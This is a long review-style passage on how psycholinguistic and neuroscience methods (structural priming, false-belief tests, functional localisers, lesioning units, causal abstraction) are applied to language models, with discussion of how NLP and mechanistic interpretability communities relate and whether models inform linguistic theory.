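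If the target's natural log probability is −40 after the matching prime and −41.2 after the non-matching one, the effect is 1.2, so the matching prime makes the target about 3.3 times as probable. Both terms use the same target, so the effect needs no correction for the target's initial surprisal.

A study using about 1.3 million pairs of primes and targets found priming in transformers. In one pair, the prime is "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker" and the target is "The guest threw the pot to the lady". The sentences share no words, not even the preposition, so a tendency to repeat words can't explain priming in such a pair. Priming was stronger when the prime and target were related in meaning, when they were close together, and when the model had seen several primes, as it is in people.

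Priming is decent evidence that the models represent something the two sentences share, but weaker evidence about what that is. The sentences share a sequence of parts of speech as well as a syntactic structure, and a model that tracked only that sequence would show priming too. For this reason, Sinclair and colleagues call the effect "structural" rather than "syntactic" priming, although one of their experiments suggests that some hierarchical structure is involved.

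Priming in a model need not work as it does in people. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) points out that language models have no real counterpart to the passage of time between prime and target. Psycholinguists have two main explanations for human priming: a recently used structure stays active for a while, or each sentence slightly changes what people expect later. Further training resembles the second process, while a prime in the context seems closer to the first.

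*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) describes a way to test whether priming comes from correcting expectations or from simple leftover activity. Some verbs strongly favour one structure, so a prime that puts such a verb in the other structure is surprising. If priming comes from correcting expectations, a surprising prime should have a larger effect. Simple leftover activity doesn't predict this. The test applies to models as well as people, and it gives evidence about the process behind priming, which a priming effect alone does not.

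### False-belief stories

Since 1983, psychologists have used stories about mistaken beliefs to study theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know, believe and want. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave the room. Somebody else then moves the object, and an experimenter asks the child where the first person will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to separate what the person believes from what is true. Children generally develop this ability between the ages of four and six.

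Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review studies that gave these stories to language models. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony. However, many of their stories came from published studies that were probably in GPT-4's training data. When Chen and colleagues wrote new tests, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

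A model can still pass a reworded test by using a shortcut. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. A model could correctly answer that the person expects chocolate by following the rule "people believe the label". In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn and the rule gave the wrong answer. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed when he made small changes like this one. Tests of agreement use sentences like "Near the senators, the author is waiting" for the same purpose, because a model that matches the verb to the first noun will choose the wrong form.

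Kosinski (2024) tested models on 40 new false-belief tasks with built-in controls, written by a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the person's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task, so one that got each story right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 43% of tasks. GPT-3.5 passed 20%, and GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

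The later model was much better, and a simple rule about labels can't explain its score. Improvements since then are harder to interpret because Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's altered stories have been public for years, and newer models have probably trained on them. Musawi and Lu recommend tests that can generate endless new items of equal difficulty. This prevents a model from memorising particular answers, but stories generated from a template may still have a plot that the model has seen thousands of times.

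### Is a test for people valid for a model?

Ullman's results could mean that GPT-3.5 had no theory of mind, or that it had one but misunderstood the altered stories. Pi and colleagues (2025) favour the second explanation for many of the errors. The model had learned from text alone and often failed to work out that a person can see through a transparent bag. When Pi and colleagues stated such facts in the story, many of the errors disappeared.

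This is a reasonable reply, because a child who didn't know what "transparent" meant would fail too, and nobody would conclude that the child couldn't understand beliefs. But the extra sentence stating that the person sees popcorn also makes the task easier, because a model can answer "popcorn" by repeating the last thing the person saw. The experiment would need further controls, such as a story in which the person sees popcorn and someone later secretly replaces it with chocolate.

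McCoy and colleagues object more generally to borrowing human tests. Psychologists designed these tests around abilities that matter in people, so the tests tend to reveal what models and people have in common and miss weaknesses peculiar to models. For example, no test of human intelligence would compare a shift of 2 with a shift of 3. Ku and colleagues add that a model may fail because of how a question is worded rather than because it lacks an ability. The same distinction between competence and performance came up with grammaticality judgments.

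Some researchers argue that a model's theory of mind may take a different form from ours. That could be true, but the claim is hard to test unless they also say which stories such a model should fail.

Some human tests need a different measurement when adapted for models. The Implicit Association Test infers people's associations from how quickly they pair words, and models have no equivalent reaction time. Ku and colleagues describe a version in which the model chooses "Julia" or "Ben" to go with words like "wedding" and "salary". GPT-4 often linked Julia with home and Ben with work, although it warned against gender stereotypes when asked about them directly. This version needs evidence of validity beyond the human test's track record, such as the finding that the associations also affect decisions the models make in other tasks.

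### How a model keeps track of beliefs

Looking at how a model arrives at its answer can also show whether it passes by a shortcut. Prakash and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applying causal abstraction to two Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Bob believes the bottle contains.

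The small causal model they arrived at works roughly like this:

1. As the network processes the story, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. The marks for Bob and the bottle end up at the position of "beer", together with the mark for the first drink.
2. The question mentions Bob and the bottle. The network uses their marks to find the matching position in the story and retrieves the mark "first drink".
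3. It uses that mark to look back at the story again and retrieve the word "beer".

They call each such retrieval a lookback. Interchange interventions can test the order of the last two steps. Suppose the source is another story, and the correct answer is its second drink, tea. The experimenters copy the last token's activation from the source run into the run about Bob and Carla. If the activation contains only the mark "second drink", the model should answer "coffee", the second drink in Bob and Carla's story. If the activation already contains the word "tea", the model should answer "tea".

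The models answered "coffee" after swaps in the middle layers and "tea" after swaps in later ones, as the hypothesis predicts. "Coffee" is the wrong answer to both original questions, so random damage or copying the source's answer is very unlikely to produce it. The result would also be hard to explain if the models were reciting answers from familiar stories.

However, the same steps would also answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?", which has nothing to do with beliefs. The models come closest to theory of mind when the story also states that Bob can see what Carla does. They then form another mark that links the observer to the person observed and use it to retrieve what Carla did, so Bob's belief about the cup changes from unknown to coffee.

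This is good evidence that the models can work out a character's belief from who saw what, at least in short stories with a fixed format. But the stories about Bob and Carla state whether one character can see the other, so they don't test whether a model can infer what someone sees, as Ullman's story about the transparent bag requires.

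## Finding language units with methods from neuroscience

Prakash and colleagues began with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. Neuroscientists often begin more simply, by asking which parts of the brain a task depends on. Their methods for finding those parts work at what Marr called the implementation level, and researchers have now tried them on language models.

### The localiser used on people

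In a functional localiser for language, a person reads sentences and lists of nonwords such as "ot momp vo detlerence" in an fMRI scanner, which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. Both are strings of letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences make up the language network, which lies mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere.

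A strong response shows only that a brain area is active during reading. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) explains that neuroscientists also study brain damage to learn which areas a task needs. When a stroke damages only the language areas, people lose much of their language but can largely still do arithmetic, reason and work out what others believe. In *The language network as a natural kind*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) cite both kinds of evidence that the language network is selective for language and causally important to it.

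### Switching off language-selective units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave 18 language models the same kind of test, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 nonwords from the human experiments. They treated each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit, so the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 131,072 units (32 layers of 4,096 numbers).

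For each unit, they compared the size of its activation at the last token of the sentences and of the nonword lists, using a t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{sentences}} - \bar{x}_{\text{nonwords}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{sentences}}/240 + s^2_{\text{nonwords}}/240}}$$

The top line is the difference between the two averages, and s² is the variance, which measures how much the unit varies within each condition. The units with the highest t became the model's "language network". In ten of the models, AlKhamissi and colleagues set up to 1% of the units to zero and compared the damage with that from the same number of random units. Averaging their results over the ten models gives:

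| Units switched off | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 56% |
| 0.125%, language-selective | 63% | 72% | 49% |
| 0.125%, random | 80% | 83% | 56% |
| 1%, language-selective | 34% | 59% | 41% |
| 1%, random | 78% | 81% | 54% |

(GLUE is a collection of broader language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.) The effect varied a great deal between models. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, switching off just 46 units lowered the BLiMP score from 81% to 56%, close to guessing. Switching off the same percentage of units in Llama 3.1 lowered the score by only 2 points.

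The selected units also responded to new material much as the human language areas do. They were most active for sentences, less active for scrambled words and for sentences with nonsense content words, and relatively inactive for equations and computer code. A regression on small sets of these units predicted people's fMRI responses better than one on random units. But the advantage was not statistically significant in either of the two brain datasets when the set was 1% of the units, which is the set whose removal does the most damage.

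### What else could the contrast have found?

After losing 1% of its units, Mistral continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". This output could reflect a severe language deficit or a model that no longer works at all. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units fails every task because it can't understand a question in words. The evidence from humans is convincing largely because other abilities survive damage to the brain's language areas, and this experiment doesn't show an equivalent result.

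*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) suggests that the localiser may have found outliers, units with unusually large activations whatever the input. Suppose one unit averages 50 for sentences and 49 for nonwords, with a standard deviation of 2, which gives a t-value of 5.5. Another averages 0.6 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a t-value of 3.3. The localiser ranks the first unit higher, although it is almost as active for nonwords as for sentences. Setting that unit to zero changes its activation by about 50, far more than the difference of 1 between sentences and nonwords, and later layers have never received such an input. This would explain how zeroing 46 units could ruin Gemma's grammar.

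The random units are also an imperfect comparison because they come from the whole model, while the language-selective units cluster in certain layers. Lesioning the language-selective units may do more damage partly because the lesions are concentrated in those layers. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by spreading its lesions proportionally across layers.

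The nonwords may not control for the same things in a model as in a person. A tokenizer breaks "detlerence" into several pieces, and AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every input off after 12 tokens. The model therefore receives most of each sentence but only the first few nonwords, and the nonword input is more likely to end in a word fragment. A unit that responds to fragments, or to improbable text in general, could be mistaken for a language unit.

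Familiarity is unlikely to explain every such result. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the components that respond to hierarchical grammars with those that respond to artificial grammars based only on word position. Some of the components for hierarchical grammars also mattered for sentences made of nonsense words, which are equally unfamiliar.

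Localisers for other abilities have been less successful. AlKhamissi and colleagues used two contrasts from brain research. They compared hard with easy arithmetic to find units for demanding reasoning, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find units for theory of mind. They found specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models and for theory of mind in only four.

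In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated these two tests on 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. In these models, a unit's activity evidently did not reliably indicate its function. Switching off the most active 1% of units did no more damage than switching off random ones, and on a mathematics benchmark, switching off the least active units did significantly more damage. Switching off the units from the arithmetic contrast also harmed theory of mind performance more than switching off the units from the belief stories did.

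If damaging a model's units produces humanlike errors, that does not prove they are language units. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) disturbed units in models that name pictures and compared the errors with those of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. At the group level, disturbing random units reproduced the human errors as well as disturbing units chosen by a localiser did.

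### Choosing neurons by their effects

A better way to test for specialisation is to select neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with attribution patching in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used minimal pairs from 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they took the most important 0.1% of the neurons in the MLP blocks, disabled them, and tested the model on the other tasks:

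| Neurons from | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same area | Accuracy lost in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

Models without their language neurons made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason, which is much closer to the human pattern. Han and colleagues disabled a neuron by giving it the value it has on the other member of the minimal pair, and they got similar results when they set neurons to zero or to their average value. These checks matter because "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" are almost the same text, so swapping values would barely change a neuron that helps the model read the problem. Since the other methods gave similar results, this can't be the main explanation for why the models could still reason.

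These results suggest that Jamaa and colleagues' failure to find units for social reasoning reflects a problem with the localiser more than a lack of specialisation. They don't show that AlKhamissi and colleagues found the same language system. Many of Han and colleagues' language tasks depend on a specific grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are", and a model can lose the ability to make that choice but still understand a question.

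Comparing the effects on two abilities also helps separate specific from general damage. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) removed neurons selective for Chinese or English from 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 models, removing the English neurons did not clearly hurt one language more than the other. When the two removals were compared directly, each did relatively more harm to the language its neurons were selective for in all 17 models.

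### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used the localiser to find units that respond to grammar rather than to language in general. They compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms in each of seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, and kept the top 1% of units for each comparison.

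When they split a paradigm's sentences in half and ran the localiser on each half, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, compared with 1% expected by chance. They also relabelled half of the grammatical sentences as "ungrammatical". If the localiser picked outliers regardless of the contrast, it should have kept selecting the same units, but the overlap was only 1.03%.

They then compared the units for different paradigms. The table shows the average overlap for the three kinds of agreement in BLiMP:

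| Kind of agreement | With paradigms of the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With the rest of BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("this book", "these books") | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject and verb | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Anaphor ("girls" and "themselves") | 23% | 15% | 6% |

Paradigms within BLiMP's other categories share a much smaller proportion of their units, such as 13% for filler-gap dependencies and 2% for quantifiers. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 paradigms. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the models have no general-purpose syntax units, but that agreement is a real category in them.

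One control makes the second conclusion less secure. The researchers replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the sentences' meaning but kept them grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped 13% with the agreement units. This is lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, though only slightly for anaphors, and higher than the overlap with the rest of BLiMP. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to changes in nouns and verbs rather than to agreement.

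Switching off a paradigm's units lowered accuracy on new sentences from that paradigm by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. Setting the units to their average value instead of zero also did more damage than random removal, which weakens the objection about outliers. The effect varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral to 0.8 in DeepSeek. Removing 5% of the units lowered accuracy by 15.2 points for selected units and 12.7 for random ones, so most of the damage at that level did not depend on which units were removed.

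These removals test whether a paradigm's units matter for that paradigm. To show that the overlap between paradigms matters, one would have to remove only the units that, say, subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement share, and check that the model gets worse at both but not at other constructions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues say such experiments are still needed.

### Agreement units in other languages

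The paper extends the comparison to Russian and Chinese, using only Gemma. In Russian, different kinds of agreement share 22% to 26% of their units with each other and 16% to 19% with other phenomena. This difference is in the same direction as in English but smaller.

The Chinese data seem to offer less support than the paper's summary suggests. Units for one kind of agreement are fairly consistent across paradigms of that kind, but different kinds share only 0.5% to 2.5% of their units, close to chance. This may be because Chinese agreement is so different. One kind links a noun to a classifier, a word that accompanies numerals and depends partly on the noun's shape or animacy. There is little reason to expect this to work like the choice between "himself" and "themselves".

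Agreement units for English and Russian overlap by 10%, and those for English and Chinese by 2%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared units for subject-verb agreement alone in 90 languages from MultiBLiMP. The overlap between pairs of languages ranged from 0% for Tamil and Breton to 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units (rank correlation 0.46). Languages with similar syntax often share vocabulary and an alphabet too, so syntax may not be the only cause.

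### Training a model to be less like the brain

The localiser studies test whether parts of a model resemble the brain's language network. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) tests whether this resemblance matters. Merlin and Toneva further trained small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 so that the models' activations no longer predicted people's brain activity. The fMRI data came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show.

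During this training, an added output layer learns to predict the brain recordings from the model's activations. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient passed from that layer to the model, so the model changes in ways that make the prediction harder. The model also continues to train on word prediction with the same text. For comparison, Merlin and Toneva trained "brain-preserving" models in the same way, but with the brain images in shuffled order. They compared only pairs of models that predicted words about equally well but differed in how well they predicted brain activity.

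They then trained probes on the activations for more than 200 datasets covering syntax, meaning, word structure, discourse and reasoning. A model won on a dataset if its probes were significantly better. Overall, the brain-preserving models won significantly more often. The result was clear for BERT and Llama, just short of significance for GPT-2 on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055), and inconsistent for GPT-2 on the radio stories. When the results were averaged across models, none of the five areas showed a significant difference on its own. Counting wins doesn't show how large the differences were.

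The evidence supports a weaker claim than Merlin and Toneva's conclusion that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. Activity in the language areas depends on the words and structure of a sentence, so training a model to hide whatever predicts that activity will probably hide linguistic information as well. The shuffled images contain no real pattern to hide, so the comparison model loses much less information of any kind. A stronger control would hide something equally predictable but unrelated to language. The two models also predict words equally well, so the information that the probes can no longer detect may be unnecessary for that task or still present in another form.

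A third set of models, brain-tuned to predict brain activity better, beat the brain-preserving models in every setting, with significant gains in syntax and semantics. This result is harder to explain as general damage. The brain-tuned models also beat the original models in most settings, but not all.

### Why results about units and directions can differ

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found little overlap between the units for different filler-gap paradigms, while Boguraev and colleagues found directions that work across filler-gap constructions. Both findings can be right, because a direction may combine small contributions from many units.

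Suppose a filler changes an activation by 5 along a direction that gives 100 units a weight of 0.1 each. Each of those units then changes by only 0.5. Swapping one of them moves the activation by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 along the direction, which is 1% of the change produced by swapping along the direction itself. A localiser that ranks units one at a time could miss all 100 if other units react more strongly to the particular words in the test.

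*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model that uses explicit logical operations in its MLP blocks. One unit in the model distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Disabling it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of surprisal based on natural logarithms). Removing the whole direction for the same distinction from the first layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. Single units can matter more in other models, as did the two number units that Lakretz and colleagues found in an LSTM.

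Conversely, two kinds of agreement could share most of their units and still use separate information. For example, the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) use the same two units but are at right angles, so a swap along one leaves the value along the other unchanged. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which models its experiments on aphasia, finds separable circuits and directions for different language functions, but also heavy entanglement between the impairments they produce.

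The two kinds of experiment also examine different points in a sentence. The localiser compares activations at the end of a complete sentence, after any error has occurred, so it may find units that respond to the error. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for what determines the next word. In "The author near the senators are good", a unit that responds at "good" to the wrong verb may not have helped to choose between "is" and "are". Running the localiser at "senators", on sentences that differ only in the subject's number, would make the two methods much easier to compare.

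## Should linguists, cognitive scientists and interpretability researchers share tools?

Psycholinguists have large sets of carefully controlled sentences, but most of their work on language models examines only the output. Interpretability researchers can read and change a model's internal states, but for a long time they tested each new method on a dataset made for it, so the methods were hard to compare. Arora and colleagues concluded that each field needed what the other had, and built CausalGym to bring the two together.

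Their complaint about psycholinguistics still mostly holds, since only 19% of the studies in Graichen and colleagues' review of syntax in transformers intervened on a model. The complaint about interpretability is partly out of date. RAVEL and MIB also compare methods on common data, though neither tests sentence grammar.

Most doubts about sharing tools concern the subject matter, and hardly anyone objects to better tests or methods in themselves. Some linguists think language models have little to do with human language, and some safety researchers think grammar has little to do with safety.

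### How the communities came apart

Natural language processing (NLP) had its own interpretability research before anyone called such work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace this research to 2016, when researchers were already analysing linguistic structure in LSTMs and similar networks. The BlackboxNLP workshop first met in 2018 and soon became one of the most popular workshops at the main NLP conferences.

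A second community began by studying image models. In 2020, machine learning research was mostly about computer vision. At one of the field's largest conferences that year, over three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences. Researchers usually explained an image classifier with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced its answer, but they were beginning to distrust these maps. In a series of articles, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI instead tried to work out how neurons and weights combine into circuits, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this project from work on saliency.

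This was new in computer vision. In 2021, members of the group who had moved to Anthropic turned to language models, and a movement of researchers concerned about AI safety formed around their work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers did not engage with the NLP researchers already pursuing similar goals. Popular guides for beginners started their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022.

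An older gap separated NLP from linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald mention a complaint by the computational linguist Marco Baroni that linguists had still hardly cited Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg's 2016 agreement experiment five years later.

Partly because of this history, "mechanistic" now has at least four meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish them as follows (the examples are added here):

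| Meaning | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Switching off the LSTM units that carry a subject's number |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals | The structural probe for parse trees |
| Narrow cultural | Research by people from the community that grew up around the term | The discovery of induction heads |
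| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI | Saliency maps |

The last row includes the method that Olah wanted to exclude. The narrow cultural meaning is also awkward because it depends on who wrote a paper rather than what they did. Lakretz and colleagues published their experiments on LSTM units in 2019, a year before the term appeared in public. Causal abstraction, which grew out of NLP research on negation and inference, fits the narrow technical meaning better than much of the work given that label.

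The broader uses of the term seem to be prevailing. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, one reader asks whether people really apply the term to linear probes. Another says they do and links to the posters from a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

### Duplicated work and signs of merging

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newer community has often reinvented methods and repeated old debates. In 2013, NLP researchers were adding and subtracting word vectors to find directions of meaning. Researchers now add similar "steering vectors" to a model's activations to change what it writes. In 2018 and 2019, researchers seriously questioned probes because some seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Sparse autoencoders have since drawn some of the same criticism, and researchers have proposed the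 same remedy of checking the features by intervention. A single method can also have several names, and Heimersheim and Nanda list those used for activation patching.

Nobody has measured how much time researchers have lost to the divide, but similar methods don't always mean wasted effort. NLP researchers had already catalogued attention heads that behaved predictably on their own. The work on induction heads went further by explaining how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who write from the NLP side, acknowledge that it excited NLP researchers too.

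There are clear signs that these fields are merging. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, safety organisations and universities, and they include Atticus Geiger, the first author of much of the research on causal abstraction.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the scattered communities have increasingly converged under the newer name. Saphra co-wrote it, as did Yanai Elazar, who led the work on amnesic probing. The survey has sections on control tasks and amnesic probing, and it traces the field back to the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. In 1991, Elman used principal component analysis, one of the methods in CausalGym, to track a recurrent network's hidden states as it processed a sentence.

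Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that money and social pressure encourage NLP researchers to call their work "mechanistic interpretability", so the shared label is weak evidence of shared work. The 2025 competition at BlackboxNLP is better evidence, because an NLP workshop ran it on MIB, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, and all entrants had to pass the same tests.

NLP also depends on linguistics in less visible ways. In *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (2025), Opitz, Wein and Schneider grant that models became fluent without any module designed for grammar. They think linguistics still contributes in six areas, which form the acronym RELIES: resources, evaluation, low-resource settings, interpretability, explanation and the study of language. MultiBLiMP illustrates several of these. Its program could generate tests in 101 languages only because linguists had already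 annotated sentences and compiled tables of word forms. This shows that NLP needs linguists to assess models, but doesn't establish that it needs them to build models.

### Can language models tell us about human language?

In 2026, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article on language models and linguistics together with 25 commentaries. Futrell and Mahowald reject both the view that models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that models make linguistic theory obsolete.

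Futrell and Mahowald expect models and people to have something in common because both solve a hard problem. A problem with many competing constraints has few solutions, whereas an easy one, such as sorting a list of numbers, has many. Different systems that solve the same hard problem should therefore end up alike. They cite a precedent from vision, where a network trained only to recognise objects developed layers that resembled successive stages of the primate visual system.

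Philip Resnik doubts this in a commentary called *Are language models models?* He argues that similar abilities can come from different mechanisms. Sharks and dolphins catch similar prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. He also imagines aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become excellent conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains, and he asks why anyone would expect to find human mechanisms there. Ku and colleagues use Marr's three levels to argue for sharing tools, but Resnik finds language models unconvincing as models of the mind at each level. He is happy to use them as tools, for example to supply word probabilities for a theory of reading.

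Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from a group of easily studied sharks. They surely would, but if the comparison is useful whether or not the mechanisms match, its usefulness is not evidence that they match. The reply therefore does not undermine Resnik's distinction between a tool and a model.

Nair and Phillips make a related point about reading. In the 1960s, psycholinguists tried to predict how hard a sentence would be to read from the grammatical transformations needed to derive it, a theory that became a standard cautionary tale. Nair and Phillips see surprisal as a much more accurate version of the same idea, a single measure of complexity that leaves out the steps a reader goes through. They credit much of the progress since the 1960s to controlled experiments and simpler models that researchers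 can interpret. The garden-path results support this view, since surprisal predicted reading times well only when readers did not look back.

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues go much further and call large language models "useless for linguistics". They argue that the models are probabilistic systems trained on strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings need not represent only strings, and that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. Hale's 2001 parser was both, since it used a grammar with a probability for every rule. This reply convincingly rebuts an argument that models can't represent structure, but experiments are still needed to show whether they do.

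### Impossible languages and Icelandic

One such experiment used "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages seem to follow. In 2024, Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. In one version, an agreement marker had to appear exactly four tokens from the verb. The models learned ordinary English faster than the altered versions.

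Bolhuis and colleagues object that the models did worst on randomly shuffled words, which aren't a language, and that in other studies models learned reversed English just as well as normal English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version was harder than English. They add that people might not pass the test either. In a 2003 study, German speakers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

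Murphy and colleagues raise a more useful criticism, taken from the linguist Tim Hunter. The experiment compared the four-token rule with a rule that puts the marker right next to the verb. A test of whether models prefer rules based on structure would have to compare counting four tokens with, for example, skipping one whole phrase. The original comparison changes two things at once, which a minimal pair should avoid.

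Ármannsson and colleagues point out that most of the evidence comes from English. They tested models on an Icelandic rule of gender agreement. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model of 2024 was right 57% of the time, and nearly all the others did worse than chance. Children seem to know the rule after hearing at most 20 million words, while the largest Icelandic corpus online has about 2.6 billion words.

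Futrell and Mahowald call it a mistake to treat the limits of current models as permanent. Their example is an early neural network for the English past tense, which critics attacked in 1988 partly for its peculiar phonetic units. Later networks did not use those units. The warning is fair, and the Icelandic models are already two years old. But a researcher who can always blame a failure on today's models risks making the theory untestable. Saying in advance which results, at what amount of training data, would count against the theory would help.

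### What a model's success can prove

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, offer a way to sort these claims by separating explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it actually happens. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counters move around a grid. Each counter stays where it is if about a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, yet the grid becomes segregated. The model undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't show why any real city is segregated.

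If a linguist claims that nobody could learn a construction without a particular innate constraint, a language model that learns it without the constraint is a counterexample. To explain how people learn the construction, a model would also have to receive the same kind of input as people, predict their behaviour broadly and correspond to the brain at some suitable level of description. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that current models don't meet these conditions.

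On this reasoning, a model's success is more informative than its failure. If a model learns something without a constraint, that constraint isn't necessary for every learner, whereas a failure shows only that this model needed something else. Desai and Nair infer that people must have innate biases for language from the fact that a small GPT-2 learned filler-gap dependencies slowly. Their argument is therefore weaker than an argument from success would be.

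Experiments with models can also produce evidence against the views of the people most enthusiastic about them. The ability to learn a language's grammar declines around puberty, possibly because experience with a first language interferes. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman point out in their commentary that learning a first language makes a language model learn a second one faster. Researchers could produce a decline only by limiting, partway through training, how much the model could change. That limit resembles biological maturation more than an effect of experience. The result shows that experience with one language need not make the next one harder to learn, though it doesn't prove that maturation causes the decline in people.

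### Do linguistic categories fit?

The problem Resnik illustrates with aliens also applies to interpretability. If a model handles language in an alien way, researchers who look only for subjects, fillers and gaps may miss important parts of how it works.

Hanna and Mueller's study of garden-path sentences gives both sides some support. Most of the features they found just detected particular words, but changing the few that matched grammatical categories was enough to reverse the model's prediction.

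Linguistic hypotheses can also fail, which makes them safer to use. Kumon and Yanaka looked for a common mechanism behind negative polarity items and didn't find one. Boguraev and colleagues found the unexpected effect of animacy only because they varied something the theory treats as irrelevant. Strict linguistic limits on alignment maps could hide unexpected effects like this one.

Negative results are harder to use. Futrell and Mahowald imagine looking for c-command, a relation between positions in a syntax tree that many grammatical rules refer to. If the search fails, the method may have been wrong, the model may work without c-command even though people need it, or people may not need it either.

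Raphaël Millière is more optimistic and argues, in a commentary that supports the article, that linguists can write a theory as an algorithm and use causal abstraction to test whether a model follows it. If the model does, the theory describes at least one workable solution, and if it doesn't, there must be another. Futrell and Mahowald welcome the idea but expect less clear-cut answers, partly because an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there. The experiments on parasite features suggest they are right to be cautious.

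### Does grammar matter for deployed models?

Someone who wants to make AI safer might accept all this and still see no reason to study grammar. The largest model in CausalGym has 6.9 billion parameters. DAS was more selective than the probe only in the benchmark's smallest models, so their ranking could change again in a model hundreds of times larger.

Researchers have since used similar methods on much larger open models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama in the study of beliefs. Small models have an advantage over large ones because a linguist can train a small model from scratch on altered text. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that the electricity costs about 36 cents. This makes small models very useful for studying how grammar is learned, but not better stand-ins for a deployed chatbot.

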